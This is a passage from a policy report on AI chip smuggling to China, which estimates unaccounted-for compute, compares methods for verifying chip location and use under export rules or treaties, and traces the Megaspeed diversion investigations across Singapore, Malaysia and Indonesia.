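A newer allegation could raise the estimates. In November 2026, The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips to China, mostly H100s and H200s. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Epoch's April list had 50,000 chips for Megaspeed, mostly Blackwells, so the two accounts differ on both the number and type of chip.

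### How large a remainder would matter

How much missing chips matter depends on what someone could do with them. One example is a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the level at which California's law starts to apply. An H100 that averages 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the size of the run by the combined speed of all the chips in the cluster gives the time needed.

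| H100s | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 25,000 | 584 days |
| 42,000 | 348 days |
| 100,000 | 146 days |

The 8,000 and 42,000 in the table are the ends of the range in the worked balance. The evidence therefore fits both a stock that would take five years to train such a model and one that could do it in under a year. An official deciding whether to act needs the whole range, because the central figure of 25,000 does not show this difference.

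The roughly 758 H100s that reach BIS's threshold for rented computing would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

These times assume that all the chips work together. Smuggled chips are usually more scattered. One Chinese vendor described orders of 200 to 300 at a time, and 300 H100s would take more than 130 years to complete the run in the table. A national total of 660,000 could in theory finish it in about three weeks, but only if one developer had collected and connected them.

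Newer chips shorten the times. A stock of 10,000 B200s would need 643 days instead of four years, and about 44,000 B200s could match 100,000 H100s. A remainder stated as a number of chips is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the chip models.

Better algorithms have a similar effect, because they reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of ability. If this number fell by two-thirds each year, for example, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ next year, and 10,000 B200s could train it in 214 days. A cluster that was too small to worry about when an agreement was signed might therefore become important two years later, even if no chips were added.

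However, competitors benefit from the same improvements, and the amount of new computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. A hidden cluster of fixed size would therefore fall steadily further behind the largest declared ones. The acceptable amount of unaccounted-for computing power shrinks each year if the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous ability, but it can grow if the aim is to stop a rival from taking the lead.

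At eight H200s per copy, even 8,000 chips could run 1,000 copies of a finished trillion-parameter model. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. An undeclared remainder expressed in H100-equivalents, which reflect raw speed, may therefore understate what newer chips can do in practice.

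An analyst could also miss more chips in a country that receives more of them. If every entry in the worked balance were 20 times larger and the percentage errors stayed the same, the country would have received 2 million chips, and its remainder would have to exceed about 346,000 before an analyst could distinguish it from zero. A single cluster of that many H100s could complete the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks.

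## Checking declarations and searching for undeclared sites

A balance of shipments can suggest that 25,000 chips are missing, but it can't show where they are or what they are computing. To find out, a government needs inspectors, instruments or informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, reviews more than 20 methods, drawing on published research and 18 interviews with experts. It had not yet been peer reviewed.

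Baker and colleagues divide the work into four checks, all limited to large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. First, inspectors have to verify that declared uses are as described. If an operator says its cluster spent March answering customers' questions, for example, they have to check that it was not training a model. Second, they have to test whether the declared models, data and code meet the agreed rules, because an honest declaration can still describe something forbidden. Third, they have to check that known data centres did no undeclared work. Fourth, they have to check that there are no undeclared clusters, either in their own buildings or inside known data centres.

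A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors had only a 30% chance of finding a secret site but a 90% chance of catching any other violation, the state would build a secret site, and the system would catch it only about 30% of the time. The state could also cheat a little on each check, so Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

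### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. Any one layer could in principle be enough for all the checks, so using several would provide backup. The last column of the table applies each layer to a data centre in a third country such as Malaysia.

| Layer | How it works | In a third country |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs records of its own work | The features travel with the chip, but the operator must pass on the records and allow checks for tampering |
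| Network taps | Added devices sample the data passing between chips | The operator must install them, and the tenant must accept them because the data are its own |
| Sensors | Added devices measure power use and other physical signs of activity | As for taps; the tenant must also supply records to compare |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Staff need protection under local law |
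| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | The host state must admit the interviewers |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | No consent, but a risk to relations with the host |

The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation, and governments have long experience with them. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, at least one would do so about 94% of the time. With 20 carefully chosen people, the chance falls to 18%.

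A foreign government can offer rewards to informants without the host's help. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act and sent it to the House of Representatives (New Kerala, 2026). The Act would reward people who give BIS credible information about illegal exports. If it becomes law, a technician in Johor could have a reason to report illegal exports to BIS, but the Act could not stop a Malaysian employer from dismissing her.

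### Counting chips at a declared site

An inspection starts with the operator's inventory, which should give the model, serial number and position of every chip. The inspector compares it with the server maker's sales records, then picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The number she has to check depends mostly on how many could be missing. These figures are for a site with 36,000 declared chips, the number planned for ByteDance in Malaysia.

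| Chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1,800 | About 60 |
| 360 | About 300 |
| 36 | About 2,900 |
| 1 | 34,200 |

An inspector could therefore detect a large diversion in a day, but not a small one. The sample also shows only whether the declared chips are present, so the inspector has to see the rest of the building to find undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check that the plans show every room.

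Physical inspection is the method governments could use soonest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access. Auditors can also direct a video tour from a distance, which costs less, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an operator could stage the tour or use AI to fake the pictures. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation.)

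Cameras and seals help monitor a site between visits. Most data centres already have cameras, but the inspector needs ones that show if someone has interfered with them. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a server cabinet, though staff have legitimate reasons to do so, such as replacing faulty parts. Neither cameras nor seals show what the chips compute. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that seals will ever be fully reliable against a capable state. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya also proposes that guards, cameras or sensors continuously monitor who enters the building and which machines they touch.

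### Location checks by the chip

Many modern AI chips can prove their identity with a secret digital key. A server at a known location can send such a chip a request and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Kuala Lumpur is about 3,750 kilometres from Shanghai, so a request from Kuala Lumpur to a chip in Shanghai and the reply would take at least 37 milliseconds, even over a straight cable. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres from the server, and no part of China is that close.

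A slow answer is harder to interpret because a busy network can delay it. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server but can't prove that the chip has gone to China. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracted the key could also make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, about the price of 33 H100s at $30,000 each. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, also found timed checks more cost-effective than inspections, but recommend adding a few inspections. Chips in a warehouse or shipping container can't answer a timed check, so someone has to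 go and look for the ones that don't respond.

An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive option, in which machines regularly check that they are still near one another. A supplier could confirm that a cluster sold to Saudi Arabia was still together without learning its address. A smuggler would have to move the whole cluster to avoid detection, which is harder than removing a few racks.

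Nvidia has built such a tool, called Fleet Intelligence. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, citing Reuters, describes it as optional software that times communication with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool, so they can show US auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

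The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 1.5% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by late 2025, by Jensen Huang's figures. Nvidia has shipped many more since. The tool doesn't send its data directly to Nvidia and can't by itself identify smuggled chips, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The customer holds the evidence until an auditor asks for it. If the Malaysian buyer of the Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai had been under such a duty, an auditor could have asked why the rack's 72 chips had stopped reporting within weeks of their disappearance.

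### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. A draft from that July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted several kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
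- periodic certificates from an American-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips
- timed location checks through a trusted server
- other mechanisms that the department approves

The certificates would let American cloud companies vouch for their own chips in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company would need an audit or a location check.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*), a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's version would give the department 180 days to issue the main requirements, according to Legis1, a website that follows legislation. In June a sponsor offered a text for the House's annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). It starts with a study of possible mechanisms, which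 could delay any requirement. By November the Senate's defence bill included the Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) cites unnamed sources who said that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put the Act in the final defence bill. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though its deadlines could still change.

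The chip industry objected mainly that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own tracking tool, so it is hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible, though it is still fair to call it untested against a government trying to defeat it.

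The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks would give attackers a new way into the chips. China's cybersecurity agency has asked Nvidia whether its products contain backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Software experts told Reuters that a location check need not weaken security. Under the 2025 draft, a company could choose audits instead. The buyer's government may stay suspicious either way.

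The Act would reveal where chips are but would not let anyone switch off diverted ones. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

### What the chips are computing

A chip can remain at its declared location while being used by an unauthorized customer. To check how chips are used, an inspector needs records of computation, which list each job with its code, its data and some intermediate results. She can rerun randomly chosen parts of a job on computers she trusts and see whether the results match. She then compares the total hours in the verified records with the hours the chips could have run. Over 30 days, 36,000 chips provide 25.9 million chip-hours. If the verified records account for 95% of them, the missing 1.3 million hours could be idle time, or they could be 1,800 chips working all month on something else. For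 Blackwell chips, 1,800 is more than five times BIS's threshold for rented computing.

Sensors narrow the gap by showing how heavily the chips were used. But because sensors measure from outside, Baker and colleagues think they suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction for sites that should only run finished models. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but limit the group's link to the outside. That link could carry text answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to customers' code.

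Network taps would produce the most detailed evidence. Cankaya's proposed system works as follows:

1. Taps in the data centre record the traffic between machines as they work.
2. The verifier receives only signed hashes, or digital fingerprints, of these records. The operator keeps the originals.
3. The verifier later chooses some records at random, and the operator has to produce the originals. An altered record would no longer match its fingerprint.
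4. Computers with no outside connection rerun the selected jobs and release only the answer both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the job used an approved model.

Frequent cheating would be hard to hide. If the verifier checked one job in every 1,000 and the operator ran 5,000 forbidden jobs, the verifier would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. Cankaya argues that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain.

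The system would screen millions of jobs a day, so even a one-in-a-million error rate would produce several false alarms daily. A computer fault can also look the same as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and then, if necessary, moving to a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty.

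Chips could also sign certificates of their own work. These would be the most precise evidence if the chips were secure, but chips aren't secure enough yet. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of the relevant security technology. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Keeping secrets from the inspector

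The records that prove what a chip did can contain model weights, customers' data and military plans. A list of who owns chips is much less sensitive, which is one reason to start with ownership. For the more sensitive records, the usual approach is to run the verifier's tests on the secret data and release only a very short answer.

Confidential computing, a security feature in some chips, is meant to do this. Two parties encrypt their data, and the chip decrypts it only for a program both have approved. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The partners in that pilot were willing, but the designers of a treaty would have to assume that each side might attack the hardware.

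A more cautious option is a small computing centre that both sides guard. The verifier supplies the machines, so it can trust the results. The operator controls everything that leaves the room, including people, storage devices and radio signals, so it can be confident that only the agreed answer gets out. Cankaya's taps give the operator a similar safeguard by sending it a copy of everything the verifier receives from them, so that it can recalculate the fingerprints.

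Human inspectors can leak secrets too. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors throughout a visit. Baker and colleagues add that a neutral body might be easier to trust than a rival's officials, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence.

An allied army will probably object even to these arrangements, because a rival could learn something from the presence of monitoring equipment. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can visit the infrastructure without seeing those sites. They think states could verify restrictions on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited degree, even after five years of serious effort.

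### Searching for undeclared sites

Finding a hidden cluster requires different evidence, because nobody has offered an inventory.

| Method | What it can reveal | Whose consent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | Orders for chips, cooling and electrical equipment | Suppliers or their governments | Intermediaries can hide the final buyer |
| Satellite and infrared images | Construction, cooling plant and heat | None | They don't show tenants and can miss well-hidden sites |
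| Power data | Unexplained demand | The utility or host state | Many other businesses use a lot of electricity |
| Open sources | Planning papers, news and social media posts | None | Careful operators leave few traces |
| Intelligence | Plans, purchases and communications | None | Other countries can't easily check it |
| Challenge inspection | What is in a suspect building | The host state, by treaty or invitation | Someone must suspect the building first |

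All of these methods except challenge inspections are available now. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site the host has not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for such inspections, but no AI agreement yet does. The tip that prompts an inspection usually has to come from one of the other methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services, according to Baker and colleagues.

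Baker and colleagues treat images, open sources and suspect-site inspections as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. It could put a data centre underground or under water, or spread the work over many small sites. But hiding a site involves people who could reveal it. Few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, for example, and any of their employees could report the job.

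The studies therefore focus more on the chips than on the buildings. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory, where the supply chain is narrow, and Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Tracking chips would also reveal dispersed clusters if the records began early enough. Millions of chips are already in use, and inspectors would have to reconstruct where those chips had been.

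Satellite images are probably least useful in the countries where Chinese companies rent data centre capacity. Malaysia's 55 operating data centres are large commercial buildings that nobody is hiding, and an undeclared cluster there could be a few rows of racks leased to a tenant with an unfamiliar name. The landlord's contracts and the server maker's delivery records would be more useful than satellite images for finding it.

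### How ready the methods are

| Study | What states could use now | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, with uncertain reliability | Chip features, taps and sensors, which a state could probably get around until research advances |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections, cameras and interviews | Most other methods, which need years of development |
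| Harack and colleagues | Satellite images and intelligence, for the broad outline of another state's activities | Checks on data-centre computing, feasible after five years of serious effort |
| Cankaya | Existing components from which to build taps | The complete system, which Cankaya wants operators to be able to install within weeks or months |

All four expect that states could check large data centres to a useful degree if the operators cooperated. They also agree that checking what chips compute is much harder than locating them. None offers a tested system, and the estimates of preparation time are expert judgements. Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, also contributed to the Oxford report, so the agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

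Their clearest disagreement is about retrofitting. Cankaya believes that taps built from existing parts could capture enough evidence to identify every job. Cankaya's working draft sets a cost target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, but does not estimate what the system would actually cost. Baker and colleagues think that tapping all the traffic between chips would require redesigned hardware, because some of those connections are inside the chip maker's own packaging. Taps further away would capture less. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Cankaya's draft asks specialists to find its mistakes, so Baker's caution seems the safer basis for planning until someone has built and attacked a prototype.

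They also differ on how much detail is enough. Cankaya considers totals, such as the number of operations used in training, too coarse to prevent covert development, while Scher and Thiergart find it useful to distinguish even roughly between training a model and running one. Even the rough methods provide more detail than an export-control official needs to find out whether a Chinese company is using a cluster in Thailand, since customer records would often be enough for that.

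### Host state, operator and tenant

An inspection abroad needs permission from several parties. If American officials wanted to examine servers Speedmatrix kept in a rented hall, Malaysia would have to let them act on its soil, the landlord would have to open the building, and Speedmatrix would have to open the racks. To learn what the servers were doing, the officials would also need data belonging to Speedmatrix's customer, probably in another country. A supplier's sales contract or a BIS licence can require access, but neither binds the Malaysian government.

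Each party can also delay a visit, which matters because inspectors see only what is present that day. Four one-day visits a year leave 361 days unobserved. With a week's notice, an operator could bring in chips from another site to replace missing ones, or move out chips it should not have. Inspectors can counter this by recording serial numbers at several sites on the same day, and location checks can show whether the chips stay there afterwards. But a new customer can start using the chips within minutes after the inspectors leave, even if no chips are moved.

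Baker and colleagues propose using reporting duties to decide who is to blame for a violation. A cloud company or host government should notice a problem on its own premises or territory before a foreign inspector does, so its failure to report one would suggest that it was complicit. This inference is reasonable for a cloud company with billing records, but it would be unfair to Malaysia today, because its trade ministry does not know who imports the chips or which Chinese customers use them and could fail to report a violation because it had not seen it.

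## The Megaspeed case: tracing one company's chips

Between 2024 and late 2026, four governments and Nvidia looked into the chips of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that agreed to supply computing services to Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, but none has published a count of them. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, while the company says it obeys US export controls. The case became world news only in November 2026, because of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive.

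### The group and its suppliers

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company and became an official Nvidia cloud partner the same year, according to International Business Times' *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had seven overseas subsidiaries by 2024. Three were in Malaysia, and the rest were in Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States.

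| Company | Country | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International | Singapore | Parent company |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Imports servers and chips and runs them in rented data-centre space |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Agreed to buy land in Johor for a data centre |
| PT Megaspeed International Indonesia | Indonesia | Works from another company's office in Jakarta and rents space in an industrial estate outside the city |

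Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers. Megaspeed bought chips through Aivres Systems, the Californian arm of the Chinese technology company Inspur, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Nvidia's sales records might therefore list a server maker instead of Megaspeed, the actual user. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of both direct and indirect sales.

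Megaspeed's ownership is also disputed. Nvidia has said that the company has no Chinese shareholders, but C4ADS (2026) found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is headquartered there, its suppliers would have needed a US licence for advanced chips since November 2023, wherever the machines were located. An inventory that found all of Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia would therefore not show whether the company had obtained them legally.

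### What Megaspeed imported

The New York Times reported that Megaspeed bought nearly $5 billion of Nvidia chips and other hardware over three years, according to International Business Times. Nearly $2 billion of the chips went into data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The smaller figure probably describes an earlier or narrower set of purchases, so the other $3 billion is not necessarily missing. An October 2025 account carried by MEXC puts Megaspeed's purchases through its Malaysian subsidiary at nearly $2 billion.

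Bloomberg counted the chips themselves, using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarises Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported 136,000 GPUs from 2023 to November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. That is about $34,000 per chip, a believable price for chips that arrive inside servers. The two newspapers' totals are close, but both newspapers used trade records, so the totals are not fully independent.

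Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule's limits were due to start. A buyer with lawful plans would also have hurried to beat that date. The timing matters more for which records exist, because Malaysia did not require permits to re-export these chips until July 2025. Chips that left for China in May or June would have needed a US licence but no Malaysian permit, so Malaysia's permit records can't show whether any chips went there in those months.

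The Information later alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 chips to China. That is hard to reconcile with these records, because it is 104,000 more than Bloomberg found entering Malaysia and Indonesia. Both figures could be right only if the network included other importers or countries, or if many of the chips moved after November 2025.

### The chips that visitors saw

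Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that Nvidia gave US officials and Bloomberg reported. More than half of Megaspeed's imports were Blackwells, which means at least 68,000 chips if the share is by number, or perhaps 51,000, at $45,000 each, if it is by value. Either way, tens of thousands of Blackwells were not in the data centres that Nvidia had visited.

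An unnamed Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official declined to say whether the number in storage matched the number outstanding. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later, it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again.

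A year later, on 9 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a gap of about 50,000 chips remained between shipments to Megaspeed and what Nvidia had told the US authorities, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026). Epoch AI had used the same number in its smuggling estimate that April. The match adds little support because Epoch worked from news reports and both figures may come from Bloomberg's earlier investigation.

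Electricity gives a rough check on whether Megaspeed could have run all the chips it bought. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had earmarked 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed before reassigning it to another customer, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (2026). By Epoch's rule of thumb, the combined 86.4 megawatts could run about 62,000 H100s, fewer than half of the imported chips. The shortfall is uncertain because Megaspeed also rents space in Indonesia and may have other landlords. It is also as consistent with Nvidia's account that many chips were in storage as it is with diversion.

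A visit could have settled the matter if the inspectors had used the suppliers' records to choose which chips to check. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see seven chips, picked at random by serial number, would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. She would find none missing if the company chose which chips to show her, however many she checked.

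### What each investigation could establish

| Who looked | What they did | What they reported | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Visited data centres and warehouses in 2025 | No evidence of diversion | How many chips were in storage |
| BIS | Made an end-use check in Singapore on 24 June 2025 | No published findings | How many chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia |
| Malaysia's trade ministry | Made routine visits to data centres where Speedmatrix is a tenant | It "has never cleared" the company | Whether imported chips had left the country |
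| Singapore's police and customs | Investigated export declarations from February 2025 | Insufficient evidence of offences by the former chief executive; the company remains under investigation | Where the servers went after Malaysia |
| Indonesian police | Searched the local subsidiary in 2026 at the FBI's request | Unused racks and no GPUs, according to one unnamed official | Whether chips had ever been there |

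The servers that Singapore's police looked into had passed through the country to Malaysia without entering the local market, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). In an end-use check at Megaspeed in Singapore, inspectors could therefore review the company's papers and question its chief executive, but they would have had to go to Malaysia to count the servers. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had made several inspections and found no evidence of illicit transfers. BIS has not said publicly which sites it visited or what it found.

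Malaysia's trade ministry rejected Megaspeed's account of the ministry's role. In a statement quoted by CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026), the ministry said its visits were regular monitoring and should not be "taken to mean that a company has been cleared". Three days earlier, the minister had said that nobody had given the ministry evidence against Speedmatrix. By 13 November, his officials were working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips.

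Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication that Megaspeed's chips had left Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* (2026). Malaysia had not counted the chips as they arrived, so his statement offers little reassurance.

Singapore's police needed records from the countries where the servers started and ended their journeys. They asked Supermicro, an American server supplier, for help and got "limited cooperation". They say that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI brought little. The minister for home affairs had described this difficulty in March 2025, when he said of a separate server case that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders", according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* (2025).

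The United States had opened its own investigation in 2024, but Singapore learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the June 2025 check, four months after its police began investigating. Singapore also says that it sought information from the countries the servers were sent to. Anwar says that Malaysia received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Both statements may be true if the Singaporean police asked informally. Nobody seems to have compared the American sales records, the Singaporean declarations and the Malaysian customs files.

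The evidence from the search in Indonesia is thin. The unnamed official told The Straits Times that the racks appeared never to have left their packaging, which suggests that nobody had installed chips there (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The police did not confirm the official's account. The newspaper says the police searched the subsidiary's office, but it also asked them about a search at the industrial estate. The location matters because few companies would install thousands of AI chips in a shared office in South Jakarta.

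The same official alleged that Megaspeed's companies had probably shipped most of their Nvidia hardware to Indonesia, and that investigators believe much of it went on to China, possibly by private jet. According to other reporting, though, most of Megaspeed's operations are in Malaysia. It is also hard to believe that private jets moved so much hardware. A rack of 72 Blackwells can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, so 50,000 chips in such racks would weigh over 1,000 tonnes. Jets could more plausibly have carried a small part of the hardware.

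### A serial number in a loan file

The firmest evidence that restricted chips reached a site connected with Megaspeed came from papers a Chinese bank filed in November 2026 on a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, to Shanghai Shuoyao. The company had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre as collateral, and the papers included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

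Gigabyte at first refused to say who had bought the rack, citing company policy. Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte traced it to the Malaysian customer mentioned earlier but did not name the customer. The Rakyat Post reports that Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation and will stop supplying it if it broke its promise not to resell to restricted destinations.

Shanghai Shuoyao confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed and called this ordinary commercial cooperation. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the same Shanghai project to illustrate its largest data centre, without saying which country the data centre was in. These facts connect the companies, but they don't show that Megaspeed moved the rack. UA.News' *Nvidia Blackwell systems installed at Shanghai data center* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found no evidence that it did. The 72 chips are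 only about 0.05% of the number Megaspeed imported, so almost nothing can be inferred from them about the rest.

In late 2025, a second borrower at the site described a server with Blackwell chips in papers for a 90 million yuan loan. Lenders want to know exactly what they can seize, so a loan file can identify a machine more precisely than a customs form. Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex in 2024, so a similar equipment list might exist in Malaysia.

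### The company's inventory and the US blacklist

On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to make a comprehensive inventory of its GPUs and independently check its compliance with US export rules. It did not disclose how many GPUs it owned, which models they were, what BIS had examined or whether BIS had found violations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. By early December there was no public sign of a result. Investigators need to know which chips Megaspeed used to hold and where any it no longer has went, as well as what it holds today. The inventory also may not be reliable, because the company under investigation commissioned it.

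No prosecutor had announced charges against Megaspeed either. On 17 November, the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation and cited 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling cases, but their statement contained no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore police are still investigating the company and six people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. Singapore has charged other companies in a case of alleged fraud and criminal proceeds involving 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, but prosecutors have not accused Megaspeed in that case.

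Before the blacklisting, the main barrier to new purchases was Nvidia's own "no sell" list. Nvidia added Megaspeed to it in June 2025, but deliveries continued. Trade records show a shipment of Nvidia GPU boards arriving for Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, according to The Business Times. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, has asked whether the list covered Speedmatrix and the Indonesian subsidiary at all. Alternatively, a distributor may have sold the boards from existing stock.

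The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List on 23 November 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* names the others as Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed (Thailand), Swiftdata and Apex. A Commerce official said that all six had some link to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The link is loose in the case of Apex, a Megaspeed customer that belongs to Alibaba.

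BIS had to name each company because it had suspended the Affiliates Rule. The reported names don't include the Australian subsidiary. If the rule returns on 10 January 2027, it will cover the subsidiary, provided Megaspeed still owns at least half of it.

Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything under US export control, and BIS will normally refuse. Shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive. McGuire pointed out that the listing lacks the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. The listing does not require Megaspeed to account for the chips it already has.

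### Telling rental from re-export

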